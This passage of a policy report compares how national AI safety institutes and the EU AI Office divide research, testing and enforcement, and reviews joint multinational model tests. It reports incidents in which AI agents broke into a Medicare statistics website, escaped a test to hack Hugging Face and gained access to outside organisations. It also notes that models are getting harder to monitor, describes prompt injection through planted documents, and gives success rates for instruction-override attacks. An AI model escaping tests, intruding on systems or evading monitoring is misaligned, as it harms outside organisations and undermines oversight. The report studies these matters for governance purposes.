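The split resembles the one between fundamental research and applied testing, but it is based on who chose the research question. Some of the 13 government projects, such as those on deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents, could well produce general knowledge. Others develop benchmarks and evaluations. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also places joint tests with other countries in the government stream.

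The Canadian institute's first budget was C$50 million over five years. CIFAR received C$27 million to lead an independent research programme, according to its report *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). If all of that came from the first budget, the government set aside 54% of it for work that academics propose. A minister who wanted more testing would have to renegotiate the agreement with CIFAR or find the money elsewhere. The British Treasury did not require AISI to set aside any of its promised £120 million for such work.

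CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten of them received C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). Such a grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, which leaves little for computing. The other two projects received C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). If the C$27 million has to last five years, CIFAR could have awarded about twice as much in the first year. In March 2026 it gave eight more projects a total of just over C$1 million to study the social side of AI safety (Davidson, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, 2026).

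One of the two larger projects aims to find ways to protect Canadian courts from AI-generated evidence. The other aims to make AI models fairer to linguistic minorities by reducing the models' bias against certain dialects. Researchers can do most of this work with models already on the market. The dialect project would have been a poor fit for AISI, because the British government told the institute in 2025 not to focus on bias.

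The institute has published little under its own name. In its first blog post, in July 2026, it advises evaluators on what to disclose about a test so that readers can understand and trust the result. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guide had similar concerns. The ministry's briefing lists the 13 government projects by subject but gives no findings, and the oldest CIFAR grants date only from June 2025. The public record is too limited to judge the quality of the science in either stream.

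In its national AI strategy of June 2026, Canada promised the institute C$50 million in new funding, as McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* lists technical research and transparent evaluations of AI models among the purposes of the funding. If most of the new money goes to evaluations, the institute will look more like its British counterpart.

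### Singapore: a university institute and government testing tools

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre's *About Us* page describes a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The money comes from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that leads the country's digital development. The grant pays for all the centre's work on "trust technologies", a field that includes data privacy, so the share that goes to AI safety is unclear.

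The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page lists the institute's interests as testing and evaluation, the safe design and use of models, content checking, and governance. These cover both fundamental research and evaluation science. Much of the applied testing happens elsewhere, with tools the government helped create.

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes one of these tools, AI Verify, as a testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. In May 2024 Singapore launched another, Project Moonshot, for developers who build applications on large language models (Abdullah, 2024, *Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative AI safety*). IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation then set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brings together testing firms and companies that already use generative AI. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that the government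 wants the pilot to shape future testing standards and help a market for private testers grow.

Singapore's programmes mostly test finished applications. A bank's chatbot can be dangerous even if the underlying model is sound, for example because the bank connected it to the wrong customer database. Testing for this requires the bank's cooperation but not early access to a frontier model, so Singapore can do useful testing without the permission that AISI needs from American companies. But ministers learn little from these tests about what the next frontier model will be able to do.

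IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes Singapore's approach as distinctive because it integrates research, policy and industry. The claim is plausible because IMDA helps to fund the university centre and also works on the toolkits, so companies could quickly start testing for flaws that researchers discover. The best evidence would be a method that began at the university and was later added to AI Verify or Moonshot. The official descriptions mostly cover aims and give too little detail to judge how often this happens.

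### India: a hub that selects projects

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in March 2024. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a hub-and-spoke model in which universities, research institutions and companies join the hub and take up projects. The projects are meant to use Indian data and take account of the country's languages and cultures. IndiaAI also wants the institute to find approaches to safety that suit the developing world, where a model tested only in English may have failures that its developer didn't notice.

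The mission chose eight projects in its first round. It opened a second round on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400 proposals, which a committee of experts from different sectors evaluated. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced that five had been selected.

Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes the five:

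- Two teams are working on deepfakes. One wants to detect cloned voices in real time. The other, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur with its sister institute in Madras, is building a system in which several AI agents look up relevant information to help them identify fakes.
- A third project analyses forged audio, video and signatures.
- A fourth examines gender bias in language models for agriculture.
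- The fifth develops tools for penetration testing, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in a system before hostile ones do.

Most of this is what the OECD calls experimental development, because the teams use existing knowledge to make something practical. The agricultural project comes closest to applied testing. An evaluator could ask a chatbot the same question about a farm loan twice, changing only the farmer's sex, and compare the answers. A ministry could use the results for one product to decide whether to recommend it. The work would be research if the team tested many products and looked for the cause of any bias.

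Tech Observer puts the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget at ₹10,371.92 crore, or about ₹104 billion. The mission also builds AI models and computing facilities, so this figure doesn't show how much the institute can spend. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar described the institute's tools and frameworks as still under development. The announcements identify who is doing the work but include no results, so readers can't judge from them whether the institute has made anyone safer.

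### France and China: who belongs to the network and what it does

France announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) in February 2025. Its purpose, ActuIA reports, is to coordinate work on AI security across the country. It joins four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
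- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit of data scientists who work on digital regulation

The members' skills complement each other. Inria can do fundamental research, LNE can make repeatable measurements, and ANSSI knows how attackers work. A country starting from nothing would need years to assemble the same expertise.

ANSSI (2025) describes an exercise in which AI specialists and cybersecurity experts practised responding to an attack on an AI system. The exercise drew on a risk analysis that ANSSI had led, with help from Inria, LNE, PEReN and other French bodies, and that 19 countries had signed. The organisers wanted to spread good practice and find out how people could share information after a serious incident.

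The exercise tested people and procedures rather than a model. ANSSI also led the underlying analysis, so the episode shows that the members can cooperate but not that they need INESIA to do so. This is too little evidence to judge how well INESIA combines research and testing.

China also relies on a network, though Araujo and colleagues did not count it as an AI safety institute in 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association links existing institutions and now represents the country abroad as the counterpart to other governments' institutes.

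Foreign governments need to know whom the association speaks for. If one of its members found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, the association might not be able to order the developer to act or promise another country that the Chinese state would do so. The association's own contribution is also hard to separate from research its members would have done without it. There is too little information to determine its budget, who sets its research questions or how much testing it does.

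### Whether a network can answer a minister's urgent question

Canada faced two urgent questions about AI in early 2026. The first followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but not told the police. On 4 March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive and said he would ask Canada's institute to examine the company's model and advise him, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

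On 10 April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, as Karadeglija (2026) writes in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Reaching that point had taken up to five weeks. The institute's official page lists the July blog post but no report on OpenAI. The minister may have received private advice, but the public can't tell whether any such advice was quick or useful.

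The request also shows how poorly a minister's question may fit an institute's skills. Solomon had spoken of examining the model, but the main problem was when a company should report a user to the police. Benchmarks cannot settle that question, which requires people who understand policing, privacy law and mental health as well as chatbots. A network of universities should be able to find such people, but it is difficult to find them within days and persuade them to set aside their other work.

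The second question concerned the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. On 14 April Solomon told reporters that Canada could withstand the threat, citing the abilities of the institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence agency. But no Canadian department or company was then on the list of those with access to the model, according to *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026). AISI had already tested the model. Solomon told the Canadian Senate that the institute was also taking part in "very productive conversations" on the subject.

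Canada gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June, when the company expanded access from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that the access came through Canada's cyber centre. The centre was a sensible choice because it already defends Canadian networks, but Canadian university researchers may learn little if it keeps its results secret.

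Canada's late access doesn't prove that its design failed, because Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and a single large institute without an agreement would also have had to wait. Still, a network makes such an agreement harder to reach. A developer that shares a secret model with AISI has to trust only one organisation, whereas a network might want to pass the model to several laboratories with different security rules.

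India's system is even slower. The government took about ten months to select five projects from the second round of proposals. That pace is reasonable for research, but too slow to help a minister who has a question about a launch the following week.

A government could solve part of the problem by paying partner laboratories to keep some specialists on call. If two emergencies a year each took three weeks, they would use six of a specialist's 45 working weeks, or 13%. The laboratory could plan for that, and its other staff could continue their research. But the government would have to arrange security clearance and access to models beforehand, and the on-call specialists would face the same interruptions as AISI's staff.

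On 13 October 2026, Canada renewed a partnership with Britain that will combine Canadian research with British skill in testing, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two countries plan regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so most academics won't see them.

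This is probably a better choice for a small institute than trying to copy AISI, but it also makes Canada depend on AISI's access to models. If the White House interrupted that access again, neither country would have early results to share.

### Academic freedom when the state chooses the topics

Every government that pays for research chooses at least the general subject. Academics lose more freedom when officials also choose the individual questions, and they lose the most when officials can stop them from publishing.

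Canada's investigator-led stream leaves the narrower choices to researchers. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) names Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI risks as the programme's first guide to priorities. A research council oversees the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes. The government therefore has a say through the National Research Council but does not choose the winning projects alone. When CIFAR announced the research council in February 2025, it had nine members besides the programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

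The rules for choosing proposals still favour some kinds of research. According to the grants website Opportunity Desk, one call was for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The council and outside experts gave 35% of the marks for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' excellence and the feasibility of the plan, and 10% for the mix of disciplines.

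A proposal that gets half marks for impact and full marks for everything else loses 17.5 points out of 100. One that gets half marks only for originality and significance loses 12.5. The difference is modest, but a scientist like Niels Bohr, who had no application in mind, would find it harder to get this money than one like Louis Pasteur. Favouring applied work in this way is defensible for a programme on AI safety.

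A greater danger is that politicians come to want particular answers. When the government launched the institute, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it would build trust and so encourage people to adopt AI, according to The Logic. A finding that hospitals should stop using a popular chatbot would work against that aim. Régis told CKOM, a radio station, that governments' shift from safety towards adoption worried her, though she thought Canada could use its strength in research as a form of soft power. The agreement with CIFAR gives researchers some protection, since a minister can't easily cancel a single study, but the next agreement will depend on the government of the day.

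Academics have less freedom in the government-directed stream. This is acceptable for applied testing, because the person who has to make a decision should choose the question. It matters more whether testers can publish unwelcome results, and the ministry's briefing includes no information on who decides that.

In Singapore, IMDA helps fund the research, works on the testing tools and promotes the digital industry, so university researchers might hesitate to report that one of its toolkits misses serious faults. In India, the government sets the themes and accepts about one proposal in 80, which gives applicants a strong reason to propose what the selection committee seems to want. Indian academics can still study other subjects if they find other funding, and a competition that draws 400 proposals at least gives the committee many ideas that officials would not have had.

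Researchers' independence from one another also matters in a small field. Bengio led the report that guided CIFAR's first priorities, and he founded Mila, one of the three institutes with a place on the research council. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in September 2026 for his non-profit, LawZero, which is developing a new kind of AI that it hopes will be trustworthy by design. That maximum is six times the amount promised to Canada's institute in the June strategy.

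Bengio is one of the most respected scientists in the field, and his prominence is not a sign of favouritism. But a young researcher who thinks Bengio's approach is mistaken may have to ask Bengio's colleagues for a grant. CIFAR already uses outside experts to judge proposals, and it could reduce this problem by choosing more of them from abroad.

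## Testing tied to standards and law: Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union

The authorities in Japan, Australia, South Korea and the European Union have tied their testing of AI systems to rules for companies. Japan's institute writes voluntary guides. Australia's institute advises regulators, and South Korea's institute studies risks under a law that puts duties on developers. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to give the Office's testers access to a model, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

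The closer testers are to enforcement, the less freedom they have to choose their questions. People who write guides can study whatever they think will help companies, but advisers have to answer regulators' questions. Enforcers have to find out whether a particular company broke a particular rule.

Enforcers also need stronger evidence. Suppose a developer has promised that its model will refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests, and the model refuses 87% of the 200 requests in a test. A model that really refused 90% would do this badly about one time in ten, so the result justifies questioning the developer but hardly a fine. With 800 requests, such a model would score 87% or lower less than one time in 200. Writing the other 600 requests leaves less time for research. But enforcement also makes evaluation science more valuable, because the developer's lawyers will look for faults in the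 method.

### Japan: guides that companies can choose to follow

The Japan AI Safety Institute works inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Araujo and colleagues listed a government council as its host in 2024, but according to a presentation by the institute, its chief researcher belongs to the agency's Digital Infrastructure Center.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has published two main guides. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is meant to help people decide what to check in an AI system. An earlier version lists ten subjects, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. The US centre covers a much narrower range, concentrating on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Japanese list suits a company that wants to put a chatbot on its website, because the chatbot is more likely to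 insult customers or reveal their addresses than to help someone make a nerve agent.

The Japan AI Safety Institute first published its other guide, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), in September 2024 and added a worked example in March 2025, according to the guide's Japanese page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). For the example, the institute's staff attacked a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model to write an answer.

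This design gives attackers more options than a plain chatbot does. For instance, someone could hijack the model by planting an instruction in one of the documents, which a tester who only typed questions into the chat window would miss. The attack on one system was applied testing, but the institute wrote up each step so that others could use the method, which is closer to evaluation science.

General guides can't cover everything that matters in a particular industry, such as whether a hospital's system invents drug doses or a warehouse robot understands an order to stop. Since March 2025 the institute's chief researcher has organised a Business Demonstration Working Group, which, judging by its name, tries out methods with companies. Early that year the researcher also worked on a preliminary study of automatic red teaming, which could make tests affordable for small firms.

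Because the guides are voluntary, a company has little to fear from showing the institute a faulty product, but a careless company can ignore the guides.

### Australia: advice to regulators, and a new regulator to come

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025. The blog hey.paris puts the funding at A$29.9 million. In the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a regulator's job. The national AI plan gives it a more modest role, in which existing regulators keep their responsibilities and the institute gives them independent advice, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

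The department distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, from "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses it. The institute studies the upstream risks itself and helps regulators deal with the downstream harms. For example, if a consumer regulator finds that a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop won't pay, the institute could test whether the fault lies in the shop's instructions or in the underlying model. If it lies in the model, other shops that use it probably have the same problem, and the regulator should check them too.

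Regulators, in turn, are to report any gaps in the law to the institute. Their reports could give its researchers good questions they wouldn't have thought of in a laboratory. But if every regulator in the country sent questions, the institute's small staff would have less time for research.

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists research on how AI agents interact with one another, how risks change as AI systems interact with people, and how better measurements could detect new risks. It has its own technical specialists and agreements with frontier developers, and it works with the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency) and CSIRO (the national science agency). According to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems, started alignment research with CSIRO and finished a project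 with the Gradient Institute on groups of agents.

On 25 May 2026 Australia and Britain signed an agreement between their institutes. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists plans to share information about new abilities and risks, exchange good practice in testing and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges. The Australian institute was still being set up, so it had more to learn than to offer. British methods could save it years of work, though Australia's regulators may ask about matters that the British institute doesn't study, such as bias.

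The government has since decided that advice isn't enough. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September and later apologised for the delay. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies. Companies would have to control security throughout a model's development, manage serious risks and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also need third parties to evaluate their models, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

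These duties are still only planned. Information Age reports that in July Albanese assigned a new Office of AI in his own department to draft AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Third-party evaluators could take over some of the institute's routine testing, but someone in government would have to judge the quality of their work, and the institute's specialists are the obvious choice. If they took on that role, a developer that shares a model with the institute under a voluntary agreement would have to consider whether the results might reach the regulator.

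### South Korea: duties for developers and a research task for the institute

South Korea founded its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the following month. Under the Act, the science minister is to establish, designate or operate a safety institute to research and analyse AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Korean institute's research task therefore has a firmer legal basis than the British institute's or the US centre's.

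The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. They cover three areas, as Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports:

- "High-impact" AI is AI in sensitive uses. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* includes the assessment of schoolchildren among them. Operators need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of what they have done for safety.
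- "High-performance" AI covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on this work, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm.
- Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, comes under transparency rules.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the high-performance threshold in about 29 days. Only a large company or a state could afford such a cluster, so the rule doesn't affect universities or small firms.

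Officials can apply the threshold without testing anything, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it used. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. AISI's persuasion experiments suggested that a small model trained for propaganda could be dangerous, and such a model could fall well below the Korean threshold. The American order of June 2026 avoids this problem by measuring hacking ability directly, but the government then needs a good test to know which models the order covers.

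Korean officials called their country's safety duties for frontier AI the first in the world. That is doubtful, because the EU's duties for developers of the most advanced models had applied since August 2025, although nobody could enforce them yet.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act is vague about how far the duties extend and which companies have to meet them. The science ministry filled in some of the detail with a decree and guidelines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess whether they comply before launching a product in Korea.

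An official can check that a company has a risk management plan by reading it, but someone has to attack the model to find out whether the plan works, and the institute at ETRI is a natural choice to do this. Under the Korean arrangement, the ministry could therefore apply the law while the institute supplies the science, keeping enforcement and research separate. This would work best if the ministry asked the institute for general methods and did not involve it in individual cases. Otherwise, companies may come to see ETRI's scientists as inspectors.

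### The European Union: what the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI. They must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not delay enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models, though the law firm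 Wilson Sonsini (2026) mentions a transitional period for some of these models.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the office's main powers article by article. The last column of the table is based on what a Commission spokesperson said in early December 2026 about the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Power | Article | What it allows | Used on OpenAI and Anthropic? |
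|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on models | Yes |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, with access through a programming interface or other means, including source code | Not yet |
| Measures | 93 | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not yet |
| Fines | 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not yet |

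For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the developer discuss how the developer could improve its practices. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

According to Christoph, the Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Scientific Panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can't do so out of scientific curiosity, so a researcher who wanted to spend two years studying why models recognise tests would need another way to get access to the model.

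### Who does the science for the AI Office

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members can warn the Office about a model and can also carry out evaluations for it. The Office would do well to give these jobs to different members, since a developer could fairly object if the person who gave the warning also judged whether it was justified.

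The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, partly to help with model testing. It has invited outside firms to bid for technical work, including a European Commission contract for evaluating agents. The Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre, does research to support EU policy and can study general questions about AI without waiting for a case against a company.

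These arrangements reduce the need for permanent staff, but Christoph says the unit for the most advanced models is small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also gave the Office new work, including supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model.

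Enforcement has already shaped some of the Commission's research. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) studies one commitment in the Code of Practice, a document that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. It examines who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risks. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Companies may find this very useful, but the question arises only because the rule exists, and the study won't improve anyone's understanding of how AI models behave.

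### How the EU has used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 developers and that developers of the most advanced models received additional questions. The subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

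In October the Office followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many such incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which interests both researchers and enforcers.

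*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. The investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. This dispute makes the line between research and testing matter in practice, which it does in no other country discussed so far. A company that measures how well its new model can hack is doing applied testing in the ordinary sense, even if the staff work in a research department,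 but lawyers may read the research exemption more broadly.

A broad exemption would leave the Office powerless at the stage when some dangers first appear, while a very narrow one might deter a university team from studying how agents escape. The Commission could reduce both problems by judging an experiment by how it might affect outsiders, not by what the company calls it. A test with no internet connection would then need fewer precautions than one from which a capable agent could escape.

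### Whether developers share less with a body that can fine them

One argument against combining research with enforcement is that researchers benefit from information a law can't easily compel. They often learn a great deal from odd results and from engineers who talk freely about what went wrong, but a developer can hand over every requested document without mentioning an odd result that nobody asked about. If the researchers' colleagues can propose a fine of billions of euros, the company's lawyers will want to read each answer first, and the engineers may stop volunteering anything.

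This is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" and the first formal requests as less simple than their title suggested. His account is about a change in the Office's behavior and doesn't show that companies now tell it less.

The events of October fit the argument and its opposite equally well. The Office sent its requests because it considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The companies may have become more guarded once the Office could punish them, or they may never have meant to volunteer much, in which case the Office needed its powers.

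Comparing what one developer gives to two recipients would be more informative. In November 2026, OpenAI gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra to AISI, which can't fine anyone. If the AI Office had asked for the same access and information and received much less, fear of punishment would be a likely reason. Someone with access to both organisations' files could check this.

A regulator can also reward openness. The Commission has told companies that sign the Code of Practice to expect more trust and fewer requests for information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not. The Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, so an engineer can report a violation even if their employer stops sharing information, though this is a poor substitute for ordinary conversation between scientists.

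### Whether only the law can secure access

The opposite argument is that voluntary access fails when testers need it most. AISI went 17 days without early access to new American models in autumn 2026 and had no legal remedy. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. By contrast, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This only suggests that a legal duty speeds up reporting, because the incidents were different and OpenAI may have discovered one much later than the other.

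Testers most need legal power when they want to check a company's own claims. In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the EU's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing a developer used. Even if honest companies might welcome such checks, a company that had exaggerated its results would have a strong reason to refuse, so a voluntary system would miss the companies that most need checking.

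But "only" is too strong. AISI has tested many unreleased models without any power to demand them, while by early December the AI Office had not used its power to evaluate a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Office has received replies to its questions because of the law, but the quality of those replies is not public. The AI Act would also have been little help with a model such as Mythos 5.1, because the Act regulates models on the European market and Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations.

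Access obtained through legal powers may also not suit research. The Office can demand access to a model to assess compliance or a systemic risk, but a scientist often needs to study the model's internal workings and wants to publish the results. A developer is more likely to allow this if it trusts the scientist and expects to learn something.

A government could keep both routes open by assigning them to different staff. Its researchers could promise not to pass on what a developer tells them unless they learn of a serious and immediate danger, while enforcement staff used formal requests. But the researchers might then have to keep quiet about an ordinary breach, which would be hard to defend if the same fault later hurt someone.

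## Joint tests by several countries and what they showed about method

Governments can also share testing work. In November 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

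The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. Like the British and American institutes, the network dropped "safety" from its name. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US centre hosted the meeting, and NIST wrote afterwards that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

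The network still had the same ten members in 2026, according to AISI, and that year it published its guide to automated evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint tests by the network and none after July 2025.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Material | Who or what graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Software that compared them with correct answers |
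| Second exercise, February 2025: languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts; ten languages | A language model and human reviewers |
| Second exercise, February 2025: hacking | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French benchmark | Not described in detail |
| Third exercise, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed agents in the main test | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two language models and human reviewers |
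| Third exercise, July 2025: hacking | United Kingdom, Australia, EU AI Office | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | Mainly software |

Pairs of members have also worked together. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office and customer service work. Singapore AISI says this test followed up on problems the network noticed in its third exercise.

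### A mathematics score traced to its cause

In the first exercise, the three institutes used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to compare their methods. The problems were already too easy to distinguish between the best models. All three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's institute recorded a score of 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%.

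In a test like this, the software lets the model write up to a token limit, then searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the correct one. If the limit cuts the model off before it gives an answer, there is none to find. If the software looks for the answer in the wrong place or format, it can mark a correct solution wrong.

The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that differences in token limits and in how the software extracted answers had caused the gap. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than six in ten of the apparent errors came from the test rather than the model.

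The British score was 94.8%. The British team had not used the eight examples that the American and Singaporean teams both used, which may explain some of the remaining difference. The usual margins of error wouldn't have revealed Singapore's problem, because they account for random variation, not for a fault that affects every run.

A larger gap on the reading test had a different explanation. On a measure that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The gap came from these choices rather than from a mistake by any institute. The American figure is closer to the best the model can do, and the British one may be closer to what a casual user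 would get, so a government needs to know which of the two a score represents.

### What happens to a test in translation

In the second exercise, reviewers in each institute read the models' answers to prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were judged acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

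One model had a much larger gap between languages than the averages showed. In Japan's own tests, attacks that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

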